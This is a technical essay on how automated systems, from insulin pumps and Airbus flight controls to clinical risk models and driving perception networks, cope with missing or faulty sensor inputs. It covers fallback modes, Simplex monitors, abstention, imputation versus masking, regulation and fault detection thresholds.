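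Control-IQ, from Tandem Diabetes Care, also depends on its sensor. The company tells users that the software cannot predict glucose or adjust doses if the sensor fails or cannot reach the pump. Its safety page recommends keeping the out-of-range alert on, which suggests that users might otherwise not notice that automation has stopped. The page gives no times or doses for the fallback and refers users to the full guide. Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Here are the top 10 tips on how to use the Tandem* tells patients that the pump may suspend or return to manual mode when readings are inaccurate or lost.

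Manufacturers also use reduced modes for readings that arrive but look wrong. If the Omnipod has paused insulin for a long time and the sensor's glucose value has hardly changed, the software treats this as a possible fault. Pods with recent software sound an alarm and enter the limited state until the user acknowledges the alarm. Insulet tells users to confirm their glucose with a blood test before they do so. Older pods asked the user to switch to Manual Mode for at least five minutes. The newer design is safer for a sleeping user, because insulin can resume before anyone responds. It could help a child like the one in Altnickel's case report, whose pump withheld insulin while he lay on his sensor.

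Medtronic sets similar limits. The MiniMed prompts the user for a blood test after three to six hours at its minimum insulin delivery, depending on the reason, and after seven hours at its maximum.

Tandem Diabetes Care's marketing page *Control-IQ+ Technology* presents staying in automation during persistent highs or lows as an advantage. The company says that more time in automation leads to more time in the healthy glucose range. This is a reasonable objection to frequent fallbacks, because a user whose glucose is truly high needs the automatic corrections. But people whose sensors work well also spend more time in automation, so the association doesn't prove that staying in automation is better when a sensor reading is doubtful. Whether to fall back depends on how many persistent highs and lows are sensor errors.

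### Normal, alternate and direct law

On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers convert the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The rules for this conversion are called *control laws*, and the aircraft has several for different levels of failure.

In *normal law*, the pilot pulls back on the stick to request a load factor, which is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, and the computers work out how far to move the elevators. They also enforce limits on bank, pitch, speed, load factor and angle of attack, so pulling the stick fully back should not stall the aircraft.

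*Alternate law* takes over after certain combinations of failures, such as the loss of several sources of airspeed data. The stick still controls the load factor, but most of the other protections disappear, including the firm limit on angle of attack. The pilots have to avoid a stall themselves, with the help of a warning.

In *direct law*, the position of the stick sets the position of the control surfaces. The protections are gone, and the pilots have to trim the aircraft by hand. On the A320 family, lowering the landing gear in alternate law switches the aircraft to direct law.

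The order makes sense because each step needs less information. Direct law, for example, can work without any airspeed data. The computers cannot safely limit the angle of attack without a reliable reading of it. High-angle-of-attack protection was one of the two functions that pushed down the nose of Qantas Flight 72. It does not operate in alternate law, so that mode would have been safer against that part of the fault.

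The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) describes one trigger for a reduced mode in its 2012 final report on Air France Flight 447. The aircraft's computers switched to this mode, called alternate law, for 10 seconds if the airspeed they had selected by voting fell by more than 30 knots in one second. They then compared the new airspeed with the one from before the drop. Normal law returned if the difference was less than 50 knots; otherwise alternate law stayed for the rest of the flight, as it did on Flight 447. This rule tolerates a brief disturbance and prevents repeated changes of control law, but it can also leave pilots in the reduced mode after the sensors have recovered.

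The crew received a message that the protections were lost, and on their main displays amber crosses replaced the green marks that show the protection limits. They then flew the aircraft into a stall, which normal law is designed to prevent. A reduced mode of this kind therefore needs pilots who can fly without the functions it removes.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

Engineers can test Airbus's control laws in detail because people wrote the rules, but they cannot test a large neural network in the same way because nobody can list every situation in which it might give a dangerous command. The *Simplex architecture* lets engineers use such a network as a controller without proving that it is always safe.

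*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a system with two controllers. The complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better. The simple controller, which engineers can verify, serves as a backup. A monitor checks the system's state and selects which controller to use. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the well-tried control laws of the Boeing 747.

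The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers calculate the *recoverable set*, all the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the monitor checks whether the system would still be in that set at the next check, allowing for disturbances. If not, the simple controller takes over.

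For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might brake at 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres a second then needs the 60 metres calculated earlier to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the switch has to happen by 62 metres from the obstacle. A monitor that detected the danger only at 50 metres would be too late to prevent a crash.

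Sensor errors increase the margin. The typical errors assumed earlier were 1 metre for lidar and 6 metres for cameras. If designers allow for three times the typical error, the monitor must switch at 65 metres with lidar and at 80 metres without it. Losing the lidar therefore means braking 15 metres earlier with the same two controllers.

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes a similar design for aircraft, called *run-time assurance*, that limits a complex function while it operates. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch can pass control to one or more recovery functions. The approach concentrates the most demanding verification on these smaller parts, so the complex function can include machine learning that would be very hard to certify on its own.

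A fair objection is that this moves the problem to the monitor. If the lidar reports 100 metres when the true distance is 50, a monitor that uses the same lidar won't detect the error and so won't switch. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but to protect against a silent fault, the monitor needs independent inputs. The simple controller may need some of those inputs too. It can brake in a straight line with little information, but to pull onto the hard shoulder it needs a view of the lane beside the car.

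This approach also limits performance, because the complex controller can never use states outside the recoverable set, even if it could handle them safely. A cautious monitor will interrupt it often. A better backup controller reduces those interruptions, but it is more complicated and harder to verify.

### When an advisory system should give no answer

A system that only gives advice has a simpler fallback, which is to give no answer and refer the case to a person. Researchers call this *abstention*. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a program that recognizes characters should reject a case instead of guessing. The general form of the rule is to answer only if

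minₐ E[loss(a, Y) | observed inputs, mask] ≤ c

Here a is a possible answer, Y is the true outcome and c is the loss assigned to referral. The system finds the answer with the smallest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is greater than c.

Suppose that sending home a seriously ill patient counts as a loss of 10, treating a healthy one as a loss of 1, and referring any patient to a specialist as a loss of 0.4. If the probability of serious illness is p, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 10p, and treatment has an expected loss of 1 − p. To minimize expected loss, the system should recommend sending the patient home when p is below 4%, treatment when p is above 60%, and referral in between.

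A missing test can move a patient into that middle range. Suppose 90% of similar patients have a normal result and a 1% risk of illness, while the other 10% have an abnormal result and a 71% risk. If the system has the result, it can discharge or treat every patient without a referral, at an average expected loss of about 0.12. Without the result, it can only put the risk at 8%. Referral is then better, with an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for discharge and 0.92 for treatment. Ordering the test is better than referral if the test itself adds a loss of less than about 0.28.

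The heart-failure tool that Sun and colleagues studied already abstains in a cruder way, and would leave 14% of all patients without a score. Whether a hospital can accept this depends on how many referrals its doctors can handle. The burden of a referral isn't constant, since each extra case may delay the others.

Abstention also relies on accurate probabilities. If a faulty sensor leads the model to calculate a 1% risk for a patient whose real risk is 30%, the rule recommends discharge instead of abstaining.

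### Intervals that widen as inputs are lost

For a numerical forecast, a system can report a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability. The range should be wider when fewer inputs are available.

The earlier example of two inputs that each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 shows the size of the change. Let the outcome be X₁ + X₂ plus independent noise with variance 0.25. If the variables are normally distributed, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

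| Inputs available | Variance of the outcome around the forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.25 | ± 0.98 |
| X₁ only | 0.61 | ± 1.53 |
| Neither | 3.85 | ± 3.85 |

If values above 2 call for treatment and the forecast is 1.0, the system could answer when both inputs are present, because the interval around the forecast stays just below 2. When X₂ is missing, the interval extends to 2.53, so the system could refer the patient instead.

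A real model's variances are not known in advance, so *conformal prediction* estimates the width from the model's past errors. Developers run the model on calibration records, which are patient records not used in training, and find the size of error that about 95% of the forecasts do not exceed. They then use that size as the margin on either side of each new forecast. The method does not require normal distributions, but the new patients have to come from the same population as the calibration records.

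Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) that, after almost any kind of imputation, this method's intervals still contain the right proportion of outcomes on average over all patients. The proportion can still be too low for patients with missing inputs. In the example above, suppose that X₂ is missing for one patient in ten and that every patient gets an interval of the same width. An interval of ± 1.05 contains 95% of outcomes overall, with 96% for patients with complete data but only 82% for those without X₂.

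To correct this, Zaffran and colleagues hide the inputs that the new patient lacks from the calibration records. If the new patient lacks X₂, the software removes X₂ from those records, fills the gap as it would for a real patient and measures the errors again. One version discards calibration records that also lack other inputs, because their errors would be too large. A second version keeps them, which helps when few records have the right inputs but can make the intervals wider than necessary.

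The corrected intervals have the right coverage for each pattern of missing inputs if values are missing completely at random and the fact that they are missing adds no information about the outcome. The Bordeaux trauma data would probably not meet those conditions, because missing oxygen entries were linked to severe injury. The clinicians who tried Haitjema and colleagues' screens found wide intervals unhelpful, but a narrow interval that is supposed to miss 5% of outcomes and actually misses 18% would be worse.

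### What regulators require

Regulators mostly require manufacturers to plan for lost inputs but do not prescribe the plan. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. It allows but does not require developers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14, on human oversight, includes the ability to interrupt a system so that it halts in a safe state, as appropriate to the system.

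These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included medical devices in the original 2024 text. That text left the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to separate laws on vehicle and aviation safety.

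The European certification standard for large aircraft, CS 25.1309, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. An AI function whose loss would be catastrophic therefore needs a backup, however reliable its sensor is.

The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that automatically adjust treatment based on a measurement of the patient. It recommends that manufacturers plan for lost or unreliable sensor signals and design fallback modes for them. This is guidance, so manufacturers may choose another approach that complies with the law.

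Automated insulin software also has binding requirements. The FDA classifies programs that work with compatible pumps and sensors from different makers as *interoperable automated glycemic controllers*. To sell them, manufacturers must meet the FDA's *special controls*, which require them to keep treatment safe when communication with the pump or sensor fails and when it returns, and to show by testing that the software handles important events during the interruption. The rule sets no maximum time without readings, so different time limits and basal rates can satisfy it.

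UN Regulation 157 sets out the fallback for automated lane-keeping systems in cars. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, slowing to a stop while normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre can begin no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. The regulation also requires a strategy for conditions that reduce the sensors' detection range, such as lowering the speed or handing control to the driver.

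The original regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at the normal braking rate. It has to drive that half a kilometre with whatever sensors still work, so even a plan to stop requires some fail-operational equipment.

Regulation 157 relies on a driver whom the system can ask to take over. WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, set a target of mid-2026 for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving systems, including those in vehicles without drivers. A new regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the countries involved, so even one adopted on schedule would not be in force in October 2026. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement behind these regulations and sets its own vehicle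 rules.

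## Do inputs go missing in use as they did in training?

Regulators mostly let manufacturers choose how a system handles a missing input. For a model that forecasts risk, they usually choose between estimating the input and training the model to work without it. Both methods learn from old records, so the choice depends on how closely gaps in future data will resemble those in the records.

Supporters of imputation say that it relies on relationships more stable than the reasons data go missing. In every hospital, low blood pressure tends to go with high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Gaps in the record depend on habits, staffing and equipment. A memo or a breakdown can change these overnight, leaving a model that learned to interpret the gaps out of date. But an imputer also depends on those habits, because it learned about lactate only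 from the patients whom doctors chose to test and has to estimate it for the others.

### What an unordered test reveals

Doctors usually order a lactate test because a patient worries them, so a missing result is weak evidence that the patient is doing well. Statisticians call this *informative missingness*. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes the same pattern in cancer care, where doctors test sicker patients more frequently and often order tests because they suspect a problem.

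In the classic demonstration, *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year between 2005 and 2006. For each test, they assessed how well the result and the circumstances of the order, such as the time of day and day of the week, each predicted survival three years later.

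The time of day when someone orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes this finding and explains it. Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the medical team's rounds three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour is more likely to come from a patient whose symptoms caused alarm. The prediction therefore depends on the hospital's timetable, and moving rounds to the afternoon would weaken it even if patients' health stayed the same.

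The review also describes researchers who found a 24-hour rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm came from sampling the sicker patients more often.

Filling in missing values does not reliably hide which ones were missing. In the cancer study, a network estimated missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before a second model made the forecasts. The study acknowledges that the second model could still partly detect which values the laboratory had measured. A developer who imputes every missing value may therefore unintentionally build a model that uses the pattern of missing values.

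### When the lactate test disappears

Suppose that an emergency department trains a model on 10,000 past patients. Doctors ordered a lactate test for 2,000 of them.

| Lactate | Patients | Seriously ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Normal | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| Not measured | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 470 | 4.7% |

A model that uses only this input learns the risks in the last column. If it alerts staff when the risk is above 10%, it flags 500 patients, including 300 of the 470 who are seriously ill.

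The laboratory's lactate analyser then breaks, and the hospital tells doctors to stop ordering the test. Another 10,000 patients arrive, as ill as the previous 10,000. None has a lactate result, so the model gives each of them a risk of 1%. It predicts 100 serious illnesses, but 470 occur, and no alert sounds. With lactate results, the model would have flagged 300 of those seriously ill patients.

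Adding more inputs does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose that 1,000 of the original patients had low blood pressure. Doctors measured lactate in 900 of them, of whom 270 (30%) were seriously ill. They did not test the other 100, who were mostly healthy people whose blood pressure is always low, and two of those (2%) were seriously ill. A model that uses both blood pressure and lactate learns that patients with low blood pressure and no lactate test have a 2% risk of serious illness. During the outage, it assigns that risk to all 1,000 patients with low blood pressure, although 272 of them (27%) are seriously ill.

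A policy of testing everyone causes the opposite error. If all 8,000 untested patients would have had normal results, the normal group grows to 9,500 people with 170 serious illnesses, a risk of 1.8%. The model still predicts 6% for them, because it learned the risk for normal results from patients whose doctors were already worried enough to test them. A change in testing policy can therefore make forecasts less accurate even for patients with complete data.

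The direction of the error depends on the input. In the Bordeaux trauma records, patients with a missing oxygen entry were at higher risk. If the oxygen sensors failed for everyone, a model that relied only on whether that entry was missing would give every patient a 40% risk, nearly twice the true average, and raise too many alarms.

### Forecasting with and without the mask

Catoire and colleagues distinguish two forecasts that a developer might want:

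P(Y | observed inputs, mask) and P(Y | observed inputs)

They call the forecast that uses the mask *missingness-conditional* and the one that ignores it *missingness-unconditional*. For a patient with low blood pressure and no lactate result, the forecast with the mask is 2%. The forecast without it is the average over all patients with low blood pressure, tested or not:

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%

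The forecast with the mask is more accurate on ordinary days because it uses more information. During the outage, the mask is the same for every patient and the 27.2% is correct. That figure is also above the alert threshold, so staff would see these patients.

Catoire and colleagues call such a change between development and use *missingness shift*. It does not affect a correct forecast made without the mask, because the forecast's formula does not include the reasons for the gaps. Their argument for this is theoretical and also assumes that the patients themselves stay the same. They say they did not investigate the effect of missingness shift.

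The choice of training cases can decide which forecast a model learns, even when the inputs are the same. If developers fit a submodel for patients without lactate only to patients who lacked the test, it gives the forecast with the mask. If they fit it to all 10,000 patients and leave out the lactate column, it gives the forecast without the mask. The second method works in the example because everyone has a blood-pressure reading, but it can fail when several inputs have gaps.

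Forecasting without the mask is harder when lactate is present, because the risk for everyone with high lactate, tested or not, depends on the lactate levels of 8,000 untested people. Catoire and colleagues show that multiple imputation can still give the right forecast if the chance of a test depends on the recorded inputs and the eventual outcome but not on the missing value itself. Doctors who order tests because of something they notice but don't record may break this condition.

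The simulations covered five missingness mechanisms, with up to 70% of one input missing. Multiple imputation without the mask came close to the best mask-free forecast under three mechanisms but fell short under the other two. Pattern submodels came close to the best forecast with the mask under all five. Each simulation used the same mechanism in training and testing, which favours the mask. A developer therefore has to choose between a forecast that uses the mask and is easier to learn, and a mask-free forecast that should last longer.

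Masked training can help with the outage, but only partly if the training records already have gaps. Suppose training hides the lactate results of half the tested patients and uses the same placeholder for every gap. The placeholder then covers 1,000 tested patients, of whom 195 are seriously ill, and the 8,000 untested patients, of whom 80 are seriously ill. The model learns a risk of 3.1% for a missing result, which is higher than the 1% it would learn from the original gaps but lower than the 4.7% that is correct in an outage.

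Recording the reason for a gap is better still. If the analyser fails and doctors keep ordering the test, the record still shows the 2,000 orders, and 390 of those patients are seriously ill. A model that treats "ordered, no result" differently from "not ordered" can give each of the 2,000 patients a risk of 19.5%, which is enough for an alert. Nguyen and colleagues' two placeholders could serve this purpose, since one of them stands only for values that existed but were hidden during training.

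### Better estimates add little when the gaps stay the same

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, compared ways of predicting from incomplete data on 19 data sets. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, using the same rate in training and testing. They combined four ways of filling the gaps with three prediction models, with and without a mask marking which values were missing, and also tested two models that accept gaps directly.

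R² is the proportion of the variation that a model explains. Improving the R² of the estimates of missing values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the forecasts by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest forecasting model, switching from the worst imputer to the best raised the R² of the forecasts by only about 0.0075. The combination of missForest, XGBoost and a mask marking which values were missing did best overall, but it beat every other method on only four of the 19 data sets.

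The mask improved the forecasts even though these random gaps carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that it lets the model apply one rule to measured values and another to estimates. When they shuffled the mask within each case, so that it showed how many inputs were missing but not which ones, the neural networks performed worse and XGBoost performed the same.

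This makes the choice between the two kinds of forecast less stark. A mask marks which values are estimates, and it may also indicate that a doctor was not worried. Only the information about doctors goes out of date when their habits change. A developer with complete records can keep the mask as an input and train the model on records with values removed at random, so that it learns to rely less on estimates without learning anything about doctors.

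Le Morvan and Varoquaux also repeated the experiments with values whose chance of being missing depended on their size. Better estimates helped even less, and on average they slightly harmed XGBoost and one of the neural networks when those models did not receive the mask. But the study did not test what happens when the missingness mechanism changes between training and use. It also left out categorical inputs. It did not test multiple imputation either, so its results are not evidence against averaging over several draws.

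### Training on few gaps and testing on many

Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, tested changes of this kind directly. On 36 data sets from fields such as finance and medicine, they trained models with 10% or 30% of values missing and tested them with up to 70% missing. In separate tests, they kept the rate fixed and changed the mechanism by which values went missing.

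The paper's own method starts with an ordinary estimate of each missing value and trains a network to adjust it. The network is trained together with the classifier, so it learns to produce values that help classification, with a penalty for moving too far from the original estimate. The table compares this method with the best of five ordinary imputers, chosen for each case after the test. This favours the ordinary imputers, because a real developer would have to choose one before seeing the test results.

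| Gaps in training | Gaps in the test | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Cases in which the new method won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 | 82% |
| Completely at random | Not at random | +17.8 | 80% |
| At random | Not at random | +15.4 | 78% |
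| Not at random | Completely at random | +13.5 | 80% |
| At random | Completely at random | −2.5 | 24% |
| Completely at random | At random | −1.3 | 24% |
| Not at random | At random | −2.7 | 23% |

The new method helped greatly when the test data had far more gaps than the training data, but it did slightly worse than the best ordinary imputer when the change was small. On a larger collection of 98 data sets where the gaps did not change, it kept 89.3% of the accuracy achieved with complete data, compared with 89.0% for filling in the average. A developer who expects the gaps to stay the same therefore has little reason to use it.

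When the rate of missing data changed, even the new method kept only 82% of the accuracy achieved with complete data, and the ordinary imputers kept 69% to 70%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time with complete data would be right about 74% of the time with the new method and 63% with the best ordinary imputer. For many medical uses, neither would be accurate enough to continue without the missing inputs.

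All five competing methods were imputers, so the study does not show whether imputation copes with changes in how inputs go missing better than masked training, submodels or decision trees that accept missing values. Every gap also came from a formula. Real outages remove whole groups of inputs together, and none of the tests reproduced a logged outage.

### Correcting an imputer for the patients it never saw

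An imputer learns from patients who have a lactate result and works on patients who don't. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, correct for this difference by giving more weight in training to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. If η is the estimated chance that a patient with certain recorded inputs has the test, the weight is

(1 − η) / η

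A patient gets a weight of 0.11 if doctors test 90% of similar patients, and a weight of 4 if they test 20%. The method requires that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and that values are missing at random.

Shannon and colleagues simulated gaps in eight data sets, usually with 30% of the values missing in the affected inputs. On average, the weights reduced the typical error of the estimates by 3%. The gain was largest for linear imputers and smaller for random forests and neural networks. This fits their proof that, given unlimited data, the weights make no difference if the imputer can represent the true relationship between the inputs. Weights can change a straight line fitted to curved data because its position depends on where most of the points are, while a flexible curve can fit the data at both ends. The weights made little difference when Shannon and colleagues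 used the completed data to classify cases with XGBoost.

These weights correct for the pattern of gaps in one data set, but not for a later change in that pattern. If the lactate analyser fails, the imputer has to estimate lactate for every patient, and the proper weight becomes 1/η. That is 1.11 for the patients whom doctors usually test and 5 for those they seldom test. The original weights counted a seldom-tested patient 36 times as heavily as a usually tested one, while the new weights do so only 4.5 times as heavily. An imputer tuned to the healthy people who normally go untested would therefore be poorly tuned to the sick patients who also go untested during an outage. A hospital could prepare a second set of weights if it foresaw such an outage.

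### A hospital that measures 22 mutations instead of 197

Sometimes the hospital using a model never measures some of the inputs the model had in training. In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in lung squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. They trained survival models on 470 patients with data on 197 genetic mutations. One test group, 102 patients in the United States, had data on only 22 of those mutations.

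Their model, SHIFT, is a transformer that ignores missing inputs instead of estimating them. In training, they hid a random share of the mutations, up to half, for each patient. Five of the six other models needed the gaps filled, either with each mutation's average in the training data or with values from the five most similar training patients. The sixth, XGBoost, accepts gaps. The table gives the C-index, a version of the c-statistic for survival times, for which 0.5 is no better than chance. Yavuz and colleagues trained each model five times on different parts of the data. For the combined score, they averaged the five risk forecasts for each patient before ranking the patients.

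| Model | Treatment of the 175 missing mutations | Combined score | Average score of the five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Ignored | 0.570 | 0.537 |
| Cox regression | Average | 0.570 | 0.545 |
| Random survival forest | Average | 0.553 | 0.554 |
| DeepSurv (a neural network) | Average | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| XGBoost | Gaps accepted directly | 0.520 | 0.501 |
| Cox regression | Similar patients | 0.496 | 0.494 |
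| Random survival forest | Similar patients | 0.437 | 0.470 |
| DeepSurv (a neural network) | Similar patients | 0.493 | 0.447 |

SHIFT's combined score tied with that of Cox regression, a standard survival formula from 1972, and its average score was lower than those of three models that filled gaps with averages. The tie arose because Cox regression adds up weighted inputs. Filling in a missing mutation with the same average for every patient adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking, so the formula in effect ranked patients by the 22 mutations it had. Estimates from similar patients vary from person to person, and here they seem to have added more noise than information.

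SHIFT and Cox regression with averages both had higher combined scores than the best model trained only on the 22 shared mutations, which scored 0.528. This suggests that developers don't have to discard inputs that some hospitals lack. Adding the 102 American patients to SHIFT's training also raised its combined score from 0.602 to 0.629 on a third group, with data on all 197 mutations. But all the scores are close to chance, the groups are small, and Yavuz and colleagues did not do comprehensive significance tests.

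Hiding more mutations in training did not prepare the model better for losing 89% of its inputs. When training could hide up to all of the mutations, the combined score on the American patients fell from 0.570 to 0.536. The study also covers only the simplest kind of change, in which the hospital's equipment determines the gaps. Doctors did not choose which mutations to measure based on how ill a patient looked, so the model could not be misled by what the mask had meant in training.

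### Who has more missing data

Missing data is seldom spread evenly across patients. In the trauma data of Catoire and colleagues, the model had less information about the severely injured, who most needed a correct forecast. Of these patients, 33% had no oxygen entry, compared with 14% of the others, and 16% had no information on mental state, compared with 8%.

The errors also varied with which data were missing. The separate models for each pattern had a Brier score of 0.129 for patients with complete data and 0.227 for those who lacked only the oxygen entry. Part of the difference may arise because patients without that entry more often had severe injuries, which make outcomes harder to forecast. A hospital that checks only the overall score of 0.165 would not know which patients get the worse forecasts.

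A model that uses the mask can also repeat a doctor's oversight. Suppose that 1,000 of the emergency patients do not speak the staff's language, and that 47 are seriously ill, the same rate as in the whole department. Because these patients struggle to describe their symptoms, doctors test only 100 of them, including 10 of the seriously ill. The 900 untested patients include the other 37, so their risk is 4.1%, but the model puts it at 1%. It has learned that doctors test the patients who need it, but they do so less reliably in this group. A forecast that ignored the mask would also lack the untested patients' results, but it would not treat a missing test as a sign of health.

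### Replaying real gaps

A hospital cannot learn from published comparisons which method will suit its own gaps, but it can find out from its own records. For every forecast, the software should log which inputs were present and why any were absent. Developers then take the records of past patients who have known outcomes and were not in the training data, remove the inputs logged as missing during real outages, and run each method on the same cases.

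In the lactate example, this means hiding the 2,000 results and running the model on all 10,000 patients. The test would immediately show that the model forecasts 100 serious illnesses when there were actually 470. Waiting for real outages would be much slower, because one that affected 1% of the patients would include only about five who were seriously ill, too few to compare methods.

The replay has to preserve the reasons for the gaps. A broken analyser affects patients regardless of their health, so developers can apply its gaps to anyone who attended. A test that a doctor chose not to order has to stay missing for the same patient, because moving the gap to somebody else would break its link with illness. If inputs failed together, developers should remove them together, for as long as the real outage lasted. For a car, developers can remove the lidar data from recorded drives, but if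 heavy spray caused the original loss, they need recordings made in heavy spray.

For each method, evaluators should count the seriously ill patients it misses and the false alarms it raises, separately for each common pattern of missing data and each group of patients. They should also include the option of giving no answer, since even the best method can be too inaccurate to use.

A replay can hide results that exist, but it cannot supply lactate levels for people who were never tested, so a hospital that plans to test everyone would first have to test a random sample. A replay also tests how a system copes with missing inputs but not with faulty ones, because a log of masks records a stuck sensor as present.

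## Can a system tell that its input is wrong?

A stuck sensor can go unnoticed in use, just as it does in a log of which inputs were missing. Imputation, masked training and planned fallbacks respond only after a *flag* signals that an input has failed. Voting among three sensors can work without a flag, because a single bad reading can't move the median outside the range of the other two.

A simple timer can flag a missing reading, but the software can flag a wrong one only by judging its value. This is difficult when a working sensor could give the same value.

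### Comparing a reading with its prediction

Many fault detectors predict what a sensor should read and subtract the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the *residual*. If the residual exceeds a set threshold, the detector flags the reading.

The airspeed filter described earlier already produces a residual every second, the pitot reading minus the predicted speed (z − v⁻). While the sensor works, the residual's variance is the prediction's variance plus the sensor's, 2 + 2 = 4, so a typical residual is 2 knots. The table compares two thresholds, assuming normally distributed errors.

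| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching a sudden 8-knot error at the first check | Chance of catching a sudden 12-knot error at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 knots | About 10 an hour | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 knots | About one in 20 days of flying | 16% | 84% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more faults. A designer can reduce both kinds of error only by narrowing the normal spread of the residuals, with a more accurate sensor or a better prediction.

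A fault that passes the first check becomes harder to catch. This filter gives each new reading half the weight, so once it accepts a reading 8 knots too high, its estimate rises by about 4 knots. The average residual then falls to 4 knots, and a second later to 2. Slow drift is even harder to catch. If the pitot reading climbs by 0.1 knots a second, the average residual levels off at 0.2 knots, far below either threshold. After ten minutes the reading is 60 knots too high, and the filter's estimate is almost as far off. Synthetic airspeed, with a typical error of about 4.5 knots, would reveal the drift well before then, but only if the software compares it with the pitot reading instead of blending them.

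A large residual can also mean that the sensor is right and the prediction is wrong. Wind shear can change an aircraft's airspeed by 20 knots within seconds. A detector that rejected those readings would hide the change from the autopilot at a dangerous moment. Data from a single sensor is often not enough to distinguish a fault from a real emergency.

### A false alarm every week

Even a very small chance of a false alarm adds up when the software checks often. Suppose a glucose monitor checks its sensor every minute, and each check of a working sensor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of raising an alarm. Worn all day, the monitor makes 1,440 checks a day, or 10,080 a week, so the wearer gets about one false alarm a week.

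Real faults may be much rarer. If silent faults start about once every 100 days and the detector catches 90% of them, the wearer gets on average about 14 false alarms and 0.9 true ones in that time, so only 6% of the alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false-alarm probability would have to fall to about 1 in 160,000 per check.

Designers can require two suspicious readings in a row, which delays the alarm by a minute. Some false alarms will still get through, because an unusually fast but real change in glucose can make many consecutive readings look suspicious. If half of the false alarms arise that way, the rule removes only the other half, and the wearer still gets one about every two weeks. If false alarms were independent of each other, the rule would cut them to one in about 190 years.

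The best threshold depends on the harm each mistake causes. If a false alarm costs F and ignoring a real fault costs M, the software should raise an alarm when

P(fault | readings) > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a fault is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of a fault is above 1%. Most alarms near that threshold will be false, and repeated false alarms may lead users to stop responding. A designer who counts only the harm of each separate alarm will overlook this effect.

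### When a bad sensor is worse than none

Software that combines sensors can give a doubtful sensor less weight instead of relying on a yes-or-no flag. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for this by comparing two versions of each of four networks that label and outline everything in a driving scene. One version was built for lidar alone, and the other combined lidar with cameras.

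The table shows panoptic quality, a score out of 100 for how well a network finds, labels and outlines objects and areas such as road. For the night tests, the researchers trained new versions on daytime scenes only.

| Network | Lidar-only version | Combined version, both sensors working | Combined version, cameras lost | Lidar-only version at night | Combined version at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
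| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

With working cameras, every version that combined camera and lidar data beat its lidar-only counterpart. When the cameras failed, the three older networks scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below their lidar-only versions. All three had trained with simulated camera loss, so that training alone did not protect them. At night, when the cameras still sent images but the images were dark, the older networks scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, though the night test covered only 15 scenes.

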